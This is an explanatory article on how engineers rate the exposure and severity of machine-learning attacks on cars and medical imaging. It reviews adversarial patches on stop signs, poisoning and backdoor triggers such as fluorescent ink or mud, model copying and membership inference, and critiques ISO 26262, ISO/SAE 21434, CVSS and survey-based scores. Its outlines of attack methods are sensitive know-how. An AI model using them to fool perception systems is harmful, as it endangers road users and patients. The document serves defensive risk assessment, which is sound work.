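# Rating the exposure and severity of machine-learning attacks on safety-critical systems

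## Attacks on machine learning and the parts of a rating scheme

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing rules by hand. Carmakes use such models to find lanes and read road signs, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in scans. The models sometimes make mistakes on their own, but attackers can also cause failures deliberately. When a failure could injure or kill someone, engineers and regulators want to know which attacks deserve attention first.

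Many schemes rate attacks in ordered words such as low, medium and high. One grade covers exposure, which is how open the system is to the attack, given the access, knowledge, effort and equipment the attack needs. Another covers severity, which is how bad the harm would be if the attack succeeded (security standards call this "impact"). A rule combines the two grades into a level of risk, which is then used to make a decision, such as whether to fix a weakness before the product goes on sale. Every step involves choices that the finished grade doesn't show, beginning with what counts as an attack.

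### Kinds of attack

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model to fit labelled examples; during deployment, the model handles new inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, describes a case in which a strip of black tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the system in Tesla cars read the limit as 85. Attackers usually find such changes by calculation. In one standard formulation, the attacker has an image x and a model f, picks a wrong label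 t, and looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

Poisoning attacks happen during training. Dede and colleagues describe a hypothetical example in which an attacker puts up signs in the shape of a stop sign that read "SHOP". Cars stop for them and report an anomaly to the manufacturer, where a human operator sees an obvious false alarm and labels the pattern "do not stop". After enough repetitions with different cars, an update spreads this behavior to the whole fleet. The attacker can then make cars ignore any real stop sign by sticking an H over the T.

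The stuck-on H in that story acts as a trigger, so the scenario resembles a backdoor, a fault that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a backdoor in a lane detector, triggered by a traffic cone or a patch of mud. In tests with cones at different positions along the path in four real driving scenes, the attack kept working across angles and conditions. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at deployment, though an attacker can also plant one through the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training.

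Model copying, or model extraction, requires only the ability to query the model. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, copied a model that looks for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They sent it 5,000 frames from a public collection of ultrasound videos, received only its top answer for each, and trained their own model on those answers and on more unlabeled frames. The original was 90% accurate and the best copy 77%. For comparison, they cite accuracies of 70% and 68% for two radiologists in earlier work. This comparison makes the copy look somewhat better than it is, because it correctly cleared 76% of the non-malignant cases, while the radiologists cleared 87% and 81%.

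Privacy attacks target the training data. The most familiar is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes the usual method. The attacker trains several imitation models, compares their responses to records they were and were not trained on, and uses the differences to infer whether the real model was trained on the record in question. If a diagnostic model was trained on the patients of a cancer clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that they had been a patient there.

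*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists model copying and membership inference among the attacks on a vehicle's models, with a direct effect on confidentiality and no identified effect on the integrity or availability of the system. Neither attack itself changes how the vehicle drives, so a scheme that grades only physical harm would put both at the bottom. But Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that copying a model is often a step towards evasion, because the attacker can practise on the copy. Whoever writes the scheme has to decide whether the rating for a first step should include some of the severity of the later attack.

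### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

In a digital attack, the attacker changes the numbers that enter the model, which for a car means first getting into its computers. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera. Dede and colleagues tried one of each on a sign reader they had trained on German road scenes. Their digital attack made tiny changes across a whole image, and the model detected more than 100 signs where there were two. For the physical case, they altered only a sticker-sized area, and the model misread a "keep right" sign as "priority road".

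They never printed that sticker, but imitated the physical constraint by limiting which pixels of a stored image could change. A real sticker must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. Attackers account for these disturbances by including random versions of them in the calculation, so that the pattern works across many views of the same sign. An assessor who reads "physical attack" in a paper should check whether anyone tested the attack outdoors.

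Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's structure and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and look at outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and describes white-box tests as a way to measure how a system withstands the worst-case adversary. Although a successful white-box attack is therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, it is weak evidence about exposure when outsiders cannot see inside the product.

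Black-box attackers, who don't know the target model's internals, can compute the pattern on a public model that does a similar job. The pattern sometimes transfers to the target. The attackers need no queries to the target, only a printer and a place to put the printed pattern.

### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason. A threat is something that could cause that harm. Some writers divide threats into intentional and unintentional ones, but in vehicle security the word generally means a deliberate act. Risk combines the chance of an event with the harm that would follow. NIST defines it as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. When the chance and the harm are both numbers, the usual formula multiplies them.

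Safety engineers can often supply the probability. A manufacturer can run thousands of pressure sensors, count the failures per hour and expect a similar rate from the next batch, because a worn sensor fails at times unrelated to the traffic around it. Engineers can also calculate how much redundancy helps. If two sensors fail independently, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 on a given trip, both fail on the same trip about once in 100 million trips.

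An attacker undermines this calculation by choosing when the failure happens. *FIGhost* (2025) describes a backdoor in sign recognition triggered by fluorescent ink, which lets the attacker control the timing. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes attacks on models that label every part of a road scene. In one of them, the printed trigger works only in a chosen context, such as on the back of a red car, and the model behaves normally on clean scenes. A million uneventful test miles would provide almost no evidence about that backdoor, though they would be decent evidence about accidental failures. Unlike worn parts, which fail one car at a time, a malicious update can reach every car of a model on the same day. Two cameras running the same network also share the same weakness, so multiplying their failure rates gives a meaningless number.

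Software bugs and design errors do not cause failures at a steady rate either, and safety engineers rely on judgement to assess them too. Attacks might eventually yield statistics, as car theft does. In 2021, though, Dede and colleagues described the evidence on attacks against vehicle AI as theoretical analysis and experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings, which cannot be used to estimate a rate per mile.

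Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels have an order but no known distances between them. Dede and colleagues rate the impact of doctored signs and road markings as "Medium - High" and that of a malicious update from a manufacturer's hacked server as "High – Crucial". These grades show that they consider the malicious update worse, but not whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Nobody can average or multiply the grades without first inventing distances between them.

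### Building a scheme

Anyone who sets up a rating scheme has five things to settle.

1. **The unit.** The assessor may grade a whole class of attack, one published attack, one attack path (the chain of steps from a starting point to a result), or a particular system as people use it.
2. **The levels.** Each word needs a description that an assessor can check against a case. "Hard to carry out" is a poor description, and "needs physical access to the car for more than a day" a better one.
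3. **The raters.** A security specialist knows what an attack takes, a brake engineer what the car will do next. Few people know both.
4. **The combination.** Most schemes use a risk matrix, a table that turns two grades into one.
5. **The decision.** Somebody has to state beforehand what a "high" leads to, such as a redesign or a halt to sales.

The list follows the order in which people usually do the work, but it makes sense to consider the decision first, because it determines the unit to be rated. A regulator who has to approve a car needs a grade for that car, while a research funder choosing between defences against evasion and defences against poisoning can work with grades for whole classes of attack.

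### One sign reader, four units

Evasion attacks on traffic-sign readers have an unusually good test record, and the grade they deserve depends heavily on the unit.

Such attacks can work outside a computer, which is what the assessor needs to establish for the class as a whole. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six works published between 2017 and 2024 that used real stickers or posters to hide a sign from a recognition system or make the system report a false one. On that record, exposure looks high.

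If a scheme rates each published attack separately, the rating depends on how well that attack performs. Wang and colleagues chose three sign-hiding attacks that had been shown to transfer to models other than the one used to compute the pattern. The original papers reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, so an assessor relying on them would grade the third attack well above the first.

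Wang and colleagues then tested the three attacks on deployed systems. They rebuilt the attacks, computed each on two public models, and tested the patterns on STOP and speed-limit signs with four recent cars from leading brands, running each of 30 combinations three times. The attack failed in every run of 28 combinations and worked in every run of the other two, which both used the STOP sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The ranking of the attacks also changed. The attack with a reported success rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while the one with 18.9% accounted for one of the two successful combinations.

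Memory may be part of the reason. Three of the four cars remembered a detected sign until they had passed its position, even when the researchers took the sign away for a minute. Hiding a sign from such a car requires the attack to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it, while planting a false sign requires only one success. Suppose for simplicity that an attack succeeds independently with probability p at each of n moments. Hiding then succeeds with probability pⁿ and planting with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, hiding works about 11% of the time and planting almost always. The older papers mostly averaged success over frames or stretches of distance, so an assessor who copies an 80% rate from them into a scheme is not rating the attack's success against the whole car. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, some attacks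 with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even in white-box conditions.

Both successful attacks were on a car that remembers signs, and every attack on the one car that does not remember them failed, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

Tests of false signs fit the arithmetic better than the hiding tests do. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people and like traffic signs to a sign reader. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time on two commercial cars. The hiding tests, which gave the 6.67% figure, used different attacks and cars, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to any one difference. A single grade for "evasion of sign readers" would still cover both.

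The attack path accounts for what the attacker has to do. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must walk up to it and put stickers on it, where an inspector may notice them. Ma and colleagues point out that a false sign can sit on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. Both attacks target the same sign reader and are of the same broad type, but they require different access, which is a large part of exposure.

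Even the car tests did not measure harm. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. They did not test what a driver or an automated brake would do next. The average of 6.67% applies to an attacker who pairs patterns with cars at random, but a real attacker could find out which pairing works and wait for that car.

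### HARA and TARA

Most schemes for machine-learning attacks borrow from two procedures in the car industry. One is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and deals with accidental malfunctions. A team lists the ways a vehicle function could go wrong and pairs each with driving situations, since unwanted braking is more dangerous on a motorway than in an empty car park. For each pair, the team judges how severe the harm would be, how often vehicles are in that situation, and how likely a driver or other person is to avert the harm (controllability). These judgements determine how strict the safety requirements must be. ISO 26262 calls the frequency of the situation "exposure", but "operational exposure" is a safer name because the term does not refer to openness to attack.

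Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), set out in the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434, is the counterpart for deliberate attacks. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses the brakes as an example. The team first names an asset, the messages that control the brakes, and a damage scenario, a collision at high speed after unintended full braking. It then names a threat scenario, forged messages to the brake controller, and traces the attack paths that could lead there. It grades the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path, and derives a risk value from the two. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs note, the standard sets these steps but does not define the grades, so two companies can both comply and still grade the same attack differently. Attacks through the camera also do not fit the brake example well. When someone puts a sticker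 on a stop sign, every message in the car is authentic and arrives intact, but the content is wrong. The team has to name the car's reading of signs as the asset and judge how hard it is for someone at the roadside to corrupt it.

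## Rating exposure: how easily an attacker could reach and use the weakness

"Exposure" can describe how hard it is for someone at the roadside to fool a sign reader, but people use the word for at least three quantities. ISO 26262 uses it for operational exposure, the frequency of dangerous driving situations. The closest term in ISO/SAE 21434 is attack feasibility. Industry surveys measure a third quantity, the share of deployed systems that give outsiders the access an attack requires. A system can score high on one of these and low on another, so a document that states only "high exposure" is ambiguous.

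### Operational exposure

ISO 26262 has five levels of operational exposure. A team can rate a situation by the share of operating time it takes up or by how often it occurs.

| Level | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E0, incredible | – | – |
| E1, very low | not specified | less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2, low | under 1% | a few times a year for most drivers |
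| E3, medium | 1% to 10% | once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4, high | over 10% | on almost every drive |

The two columns can give different ratings for the same situation. Suppose a typical half-hour drive includes one stop sign, and the car spends ten seconds approaching it. That is about 0.6% of the time, or E2, but it happens on almost every drive, which makes it E4. The share of time suits a fault that does harm only if it occurs during the situation, while frequency suits a fault that is already present when the situation arises.

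Both columns make sense for accidents. If a fault occurs at random once in 10,000 hours, and the car spends 0.6% of its time approaching stop signs, a fault will occur during an approach about once in 1.7 million hours. A safety team is right to count how rare the situation is, because it makes the accident about 170 times less likely.

The exposure grade shouldn't be lowered in this way when someone sticks a patch on the stop sign, because the patch causes the fault exactly where it is dangerous. The scale can even give a low grade to a situation that an attacker who wants a crash would look for, such as a stop sign just behind a bend on a wet road at dusk, because that combination is rare.

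Operational exposure is still somewhat useful when the attacker can't control timing. Poisoned training data that makes a model slightly worse at everything behaves much like an ordinary defect. An attacker who wants to hurt a particular driver also has to wait for that driver to pass, although one willing to target any car only needs some traffic.

### Attack feasibility in points

Under ISO/SAE 21434, every attack path gets a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). An annex to the standard gives three example approaches to choosing the rating, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares them in detail.

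The most elaborate of these methods calculates attack potential. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The assessor picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points, which Breier and Hou list as follows.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
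| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points measure how much an attack requires, so a higher total means a less feasible attack.

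Time has by far the largest jump in points between levels. An attack that takes five weeks instead of four gains 13 points, while the medium band is only six points wide and the low band five. Published values also differ. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points for up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. A path that scores 13 with the smaller value scores 20 with the larger one, so the same attack's rating drops from high to low.

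The terms for expertise come from conventional computer security. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, a proficient attacker is familiar with the security behavior of the system, and an expert knows about algorithms, hardware, attack techniques, tools and cryptography. A graduate student who regularly computes adversarial patches but knows nothing about cryptography fits neither description well. Most assessors would probably choose "expert", but they would be guessing at what the scale's designers intended.

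### A printed patch, scored twice

An attacker could use a white-box or black-box method to design a printed patch that makes one model of car miss a stop sign. In the white-box version, the attacker computes the patch on the manufacturer's network, which only a few employees can see. In the black-box version, the attacker computes it on a public model and hopes it also works on the car. The levels below are illustrative.

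| Factor | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | strictly confidential: 11 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Sum | 22 | 11 |
| Feasibility | low | high |

The better-informed attacker's attack is rated less feasible because the points reflect what the attacker must first obtain, and a secret network is hard to obtain. This holds even though full knowledge makes a patch more likely to work. The two-band gap comes entirely from the knowledge row. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports a shift of the same size for another attack, where dropping the knowledge requirement removed 13 points.

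The white-box rating depends on how well the manufacturer guards the network. If the parameters are only "confidential", the sum falls to 18, which is medium. Someone who buys the right computer from a scrapped car may be able to recover them. Breier and Hou would treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from such a computer. Extracting the network might then require specialized equipment, for a total of 15 if the whole job takes no more than a month. If it takes six weeks, the total is 28 and feasibility is very low.

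The black-box rating is nearly as fragile. Replacing the expert with a proficient attacker doesn't change the rating, since the sum only falls from 11 to 8. But if the sign stands at a busy junction and the assessor calls the window of opportunity "moderate", the sum is 14 and the rating is medium. If the work takes five weeks, the sum is 24 and the rating is low.

That last case matters because the 11 points assume that the transferred patch works. In the car tests by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 combinations of patch and car failed every time. An attacker targeting one particular car might have to hire it and try many patches, and might never find one that works. The scale has no row for the chance of success, so an honest assessor has to count the search as elapsed time. The choice between "high" and "low" then depends on whether the search takes four weeks or five, and nobody seems to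 have measured how long it takes.

Counting the search time also affects which path the team should worry about. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating among them. Breier and Hou add a comparison that doesn't use points, in which one path dominates another if it requires no more of the attacker on any factor and can cause at least as much damage. With the scores above, the black-box patch dominates the white-box one, so a manufacturer would gain little from guarding its parameters more closely. If the black-box search takes half a year, the black-box patch no longer dominates, and keeping the parameters secret becomes useful.

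Some researchers adapt the factors to fit machine learning. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, rates knowledge as white-, grey- or black-box and window of opportunity by the attacker's distance from the victim. It also rates equipment and expertise, but not elapsed time, the factor with the most points in the original scheme. Its knowledge scale is easier to apply to a published attack, but it measures how much knowledge of the model the attack needs, whereas the original levels measure how closely the owner guards that information. A white-box attack on an open-source driving model needs full knowledge of the model but would score 0 points on the original scale, because anyone can download the model.

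An assessor might also doubt whether a single sum is the right format. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on automated-driving models by Schröder and Breier, who measured the attacker's effort with separate indicators and concluded that one value could not express it.

### Ratings from the attack vector

The other two approaches in the annex need much less judgement. In the attack-vector approach, the assessor considers only where the attacker has to be. The assessor rates feasibility as high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

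The remaining approach borrows from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to score software flaws. It computes an exploitability value

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

from weights for the attack vector V, the complexity of the attack C, the privileges it requires P, and whether a user has to do something U. Any value up to 1.05 means very low feasibility. As Breier and Hou show, a physical attack can never score above that. The weight for a physical vector is 0.20, and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.77 · 0.85 · 0.85, or about 0.556, so E is at most 0.91. The simplest imaginable physical attack on a completely undefended system still rates very low.

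Breier and Hou had chips in mind, where this cap gives the same rating to a key behind an open debugging port and a key inside a certified secure component. It is also unclear which vector applies to stickers on signs. "Physical" fits badly because the attacker touches the sign but never the car, and "adjacent" was meant for things like nearby wireless networks. With high complexity, no privileges and no user action, a physical vector gives E = 0.52, which is in the very low band, while an adjacent one gives about 1.6, which is above it. In the simpler approach, changing the vector from physical to adjacent moves the sticker from very low to medium.

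These methods are fast, and two assessors who agree on the vector will mostly agree on the result. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) uses the CVSS option to rate large numbers of attack paths, but allows any other suitable rating in its place. For attacks through a camera, though, agreement on the vector is of little use, because the rating would be the same whether every sticker fools the car or none does.

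Breier and Hou argue that rating a hardware attack "very low" amounts to claiming that the hardware resists it, even if no one has checked. They propose giving no credit for resistance until the manufacturer has evidence of it. The same rule would make sense for machine learning. A manufacturer that rates its exposure to patches as very low should be able to show results from testing patches on its own cars, including patches that the testers adapted to its network.

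### Ranking attacks by how likely someone is to use them

None of these approaches accounts for whether an attacker would choose one attack over another, which Chakraborty and Chen (2024) tried to rate in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and sorted the attacks into eight kinds. Their "daily-life risk" is the likelihood that someone will use a given kind of attack in real life.

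Laser attacks prompted Chakraborty and Chen to rate exposure. Researchers have reported high success rates for these attacks, but the set-up includes an oscilloscope, an amplifier, lenses, a camera tracking system and a motorised mount. Chakraborty and Chen estimate that it costs around $10,000, and point out that it is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street.

They name seven metrics: the attacker's knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to conditions such as weather and light, deployability (how little effort the attack takes in the real world), stealthiness, cost, and evaluation level (whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle). They score only deployability, stealthiness and cost. A grade that favours the attacker counts as 1, a medium grade as 2/3 and an unfavourable one as 1/3, and they multiply the three values to get the score.

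| Kind of attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Light projection | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
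| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Acoustic signal | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

The attack with the highest exposure rating is a poster of a pedestrian, which barely counts as an attack on machine learning because it needs no calculation. A system whose camera lacks depth information may detect the poster as a person. People could easily take it for an advertisement, whereas the noisy pattern of a patch might catch someone's eye. Simple, cheap attacks would plausibly come first, so defenders should probably take posters more seriously than researchers do.

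The numbers are less trustworthy. Chakraborty and Chen call the values subjective and write that real ones would require a user study. They treat each value as the likelihood of the attack given one metric, and multiply the values because they take the metrics to be independent. Independence doesn't justify multiplying them. If an attack has a 50% chance of use, and two metrics each leave that chance unchanged, the chance given both is still 50%, but the product is 25%. Also, a score of 1, taken literally, would mean that a printed image is certain to appear.

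The ranking is somewhat more robust than the scores, but only at the extremes. If the cost of a 3D object were rated medium instead of high, its score would double to 0.67, moving it from fourth place to a tie for second. At the bottom, three kinds of attack tie at the lowest score the formula allows. The gap between patch and laser attacks also depends on the scoring method. Under this formula, a laser attack scores one-eighteenth as much as a patch attack. In attack-potential points, a laser attack with the same levels as the black-box patch above, except for specialized equipment, would score 15 instead of 11, which is only one band lower.

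Despite its name, daily-life risk doesn't measure harm. A projected figure that makes a car brake in an empty street could get the same score as a camouflaged lorry that the car drives into at speed. The score also leaves out effectiveness, one of the four metrics that Chakraborty and Chen left for later work, so an attack that always fails would keep its place in the ranking. The score covers only part of exposure (effort, cost and the chance of getting caught), so anyone who wants a level of risk would still need to add the rest of exposure and a rating for severity.

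### How many systems meet an attack's preconditions

A feasibility rating covers one system. For a class of attacks, it would be useful to know how many real systems are open to it. The usual sources are two surveys by Kathrin Grosse and co-workers, but people sometimes mix up what the surveys measured.

For the earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, whom they recruited through their own contacts, social media and online communities. The largest groups worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%). The paper's discussion refers to "our 16% exposure". This appears to mean the share of participants who had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, not the share of systems open to attack. The results section gives the share of participants as 17.3%, or 24 people.

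Grosse and colleagues found that only five of those 24 participants had described attacks on a model, which is 3.6% of the full sample. Of the other answers, six described data breaches, four described incidents such as stolen computing resources, and nine were too vague to classify. Two of the five cases concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers who labelled data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

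The 16% figure covers past incidents of many kinds, so it doesn't measure how many systems an attacker could reach. A company can be highly exposed without having had an incident, or can have had one without noticing. The figure could also be too low for deployments where attacks are possible, because it includes deployments where they are not.

In the second survey, run between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners directly whether third parties could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Their paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compares the answers with the access each kind of attack requires.

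| Attack | Share of participants whose systems met the access conditions |
|---|---|
| White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | 4.7% |
| Model copying | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

The gap between the two kinds of evasion supports the worked example, because most attackers can't get the model's parameters. Even the black-box figure is on the high side, because many published attacks need a large number of queries. Of 11 black-box methods that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit.

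The backdoor figure, by contrast, is probably too low, because it counts only systems where an outsider can both alter the company's own training data and submit inputs. But 48.1% of participants said they took models from third parties and trained them further, and those models could already contain a backdoor. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% drew some of it from public sources, where someone might have tampered with it earlier.

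The survey has a more basic limitation for cars, because only 9.2% of participants (about 25 people) worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the reported shares are for the whole sample. The question about inputs also suits an online service better than a vehicle. An engineer might truthfully answer that no third party can submit data to the car's sign reader, even though anyone can put a poster in front of its camera. In the earlier survey, the most common reason for dismissing evasion was that an attacker could not access the inputs, but that reason does not apply on a public road. Grosse and Alahi have since rated the exposure of autonomous vehicles specifically.

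Both surveys are also dated. The second deliberately excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and its participants described systems from the first half of 2023. There seems to be no newer survey of the same preconditions. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* covers a survey of 102 senior security leaders by the vendor SandboxAQ, which found that 79% of organizations ran AI in production and 6% had a comprehensive security strategy for it. Those figures measure how well companies have prepared, and a company with no strategy may still run a model that no outsider can reach.

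### Why exposure ratings age

An operational exposure grade can last for decades because the share of driving that happens in rain, for example, hardly changes. A feasibility rating can go out of date as soon as somebody publishes an attack method, because the next attacker can then skip most of the work of finding the weakness and developing a way to exploit it. The time this work takes is part of the elapsed time factor, which assessors rate against what experts know when the rating is made.

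Breier and Hou give a hardware example in which the same attack on the same chip gets all four possible ratings, depending on when it is done and by whom. The attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the chip while it checks whether an update is genuine. The first person to do this has to search for the right position and timing, which gives a sum of 27 and a rating of very low. Someone who follows a published procedure on their own car needs about a week, and the sum falls to 11, which is rated high. The sum is 15 for a workshop employee and 21 for a stranger who has to remove the part and put it back unnoticed.

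Ratings for patch attacks should go out of date even faster, because the finished exploit is a picture. Creating the white-box patch above scored 22 points. If its inventor posts the file, a follower needs a printer, a few minutes at the sign and no special knowledge, which scores 1 point in total. Smart-card evaluators account for this by rating the effort to create an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. They recommend that teams rate hardware attacks by the effort to repeat them by default, since vehicles can be in service for well over a decade and attack procedures become available in that time.

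Better tools have a similar effect without any publication. In attack potential, "expert" and "six months" mean an expert working for six months with today's software. A patch that needs both, plus easy access to the sign, scores 24 points, a low rating. If an AI system that writes and debugs code lets a proficient attacker finish within a month, the sum is 8 and the rating is high. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post on how quickly AI systems are improving at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. It did not measure attacks on vehicles, so assessors cannot use it to work out how many points to subtract from a patch. It does give them a reason to doubt old entries for time and expertise, particularly where the work is mostly programming. It is less obvious that software shortens the physical work, because an attacker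 still has to print the pattern, drive past it in changing light and find out whether the car reacts.

Equipment gets cheaper too. Breier and Hou report that tools for disturbing a chip's supply voltage now start at tens of dollars, and tools for producing electromagnetic pulses start at a few hundred. The $10,000 laser in Chakraborty and Chen's ranking may also get cheaper, which would raise its score even if lasers remained just as conspicuous.

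Ratings can also become too pessimistic. An adversarial patch computed for one version of a network may stop working after an update, and a manufacturer can make the attack harder by adding a memory for signs or a second sensor. Because exposure can fall as well as rise, an expiry date alone is a crude remedy. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, argue that teams need to reassess risks continually as attackers and systems change, and that the large tables most teams use to record risks make this tedious and error-prone.

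Breier and Hou list events that should prompt a team to revisit a hardware decision, including a change to the system's architecture, the addition of a new kind of attacker to the scope, and the publication of an attack on a related component. A team that rates attacks on a model could add the release of a retrained network and the appearance of a public model that closely resembles its own. It would also need to record the five levels behind each rating, because a later reader couldn't tell from "low" alone whether the rating depended on a secret that has since leaked.

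## Rating severity: from a model's error to physical harm

A misclassified stop sign hurts someone only if the car's software acts on the error, the car does something dangerous as a result, and somebody is in the way. A severity rating is a single grade for this whole chain of events, so two assessors who agree about the attack can still grade it differently if they picture different junctions.

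### One missed frame and a missed approach

A car with a camera that takes 20 frames per second might approach a stop sign at 30 mph. A detector searches each frame for signs, and a tracker links the detections over time. A planner uses the tracked signs to decide where to stop, and a controller operates the brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list typical tracker settings. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the tracker registers an object after four consecutive frames with a detection and drops it after six consecutive frames without one.

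An attack that hides the sign in a single frame does not remove a sign the tracker has already registered. If the tracker is still counting the four detections it needs, the count restarts, which delays registration by at most four frames, or about 2.7 metres of travel. The car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the miss almost always causes no harm, and the delay matters only if the detector finds the sign at the last moment.

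If the attack hides the sign throughout the approach, the planner does not stop the car, and it enters the junction at 30 mph. If the junction is empty, nothing else happens. If there is traffic, the car might hit another vehicle from the side or run over a pedestrian, unless a driver brakes in time. The same model error could therefore warrant any severity grade from the lowest to the highest.

Most attacks fall between these extremes, and where the detector misses the sign matters more than how many times it does. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, detecting the sign is too late to stop, and from very far away the detector can't detect even an unaltered sign. The attack therefore has to cause misses between those two distances.

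### Fooling the model without fooling the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, ran detectors on the footage, and fed the detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. They tried five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign from the detector between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line.

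The attack's 71.2% success rate is an average over nine distance bands, five of them beyond 20 metres, where the detector didn't find the unaltered sign either. At the distances that mattered for stopping, the attack succeeded only 33.1% of the time.

The attacks no longer looked harmless after Wang, Luo and colleagues recalculated the patches for the sizes at which a camera sees the sign on the critical stretch. Across six combinations of attack and speed, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, with rates from 10% to 100%. The earlier rate of zero was due to the old patches, so an assessor who attributed it to the car would have been wrong as soon as somebody improved the patches.

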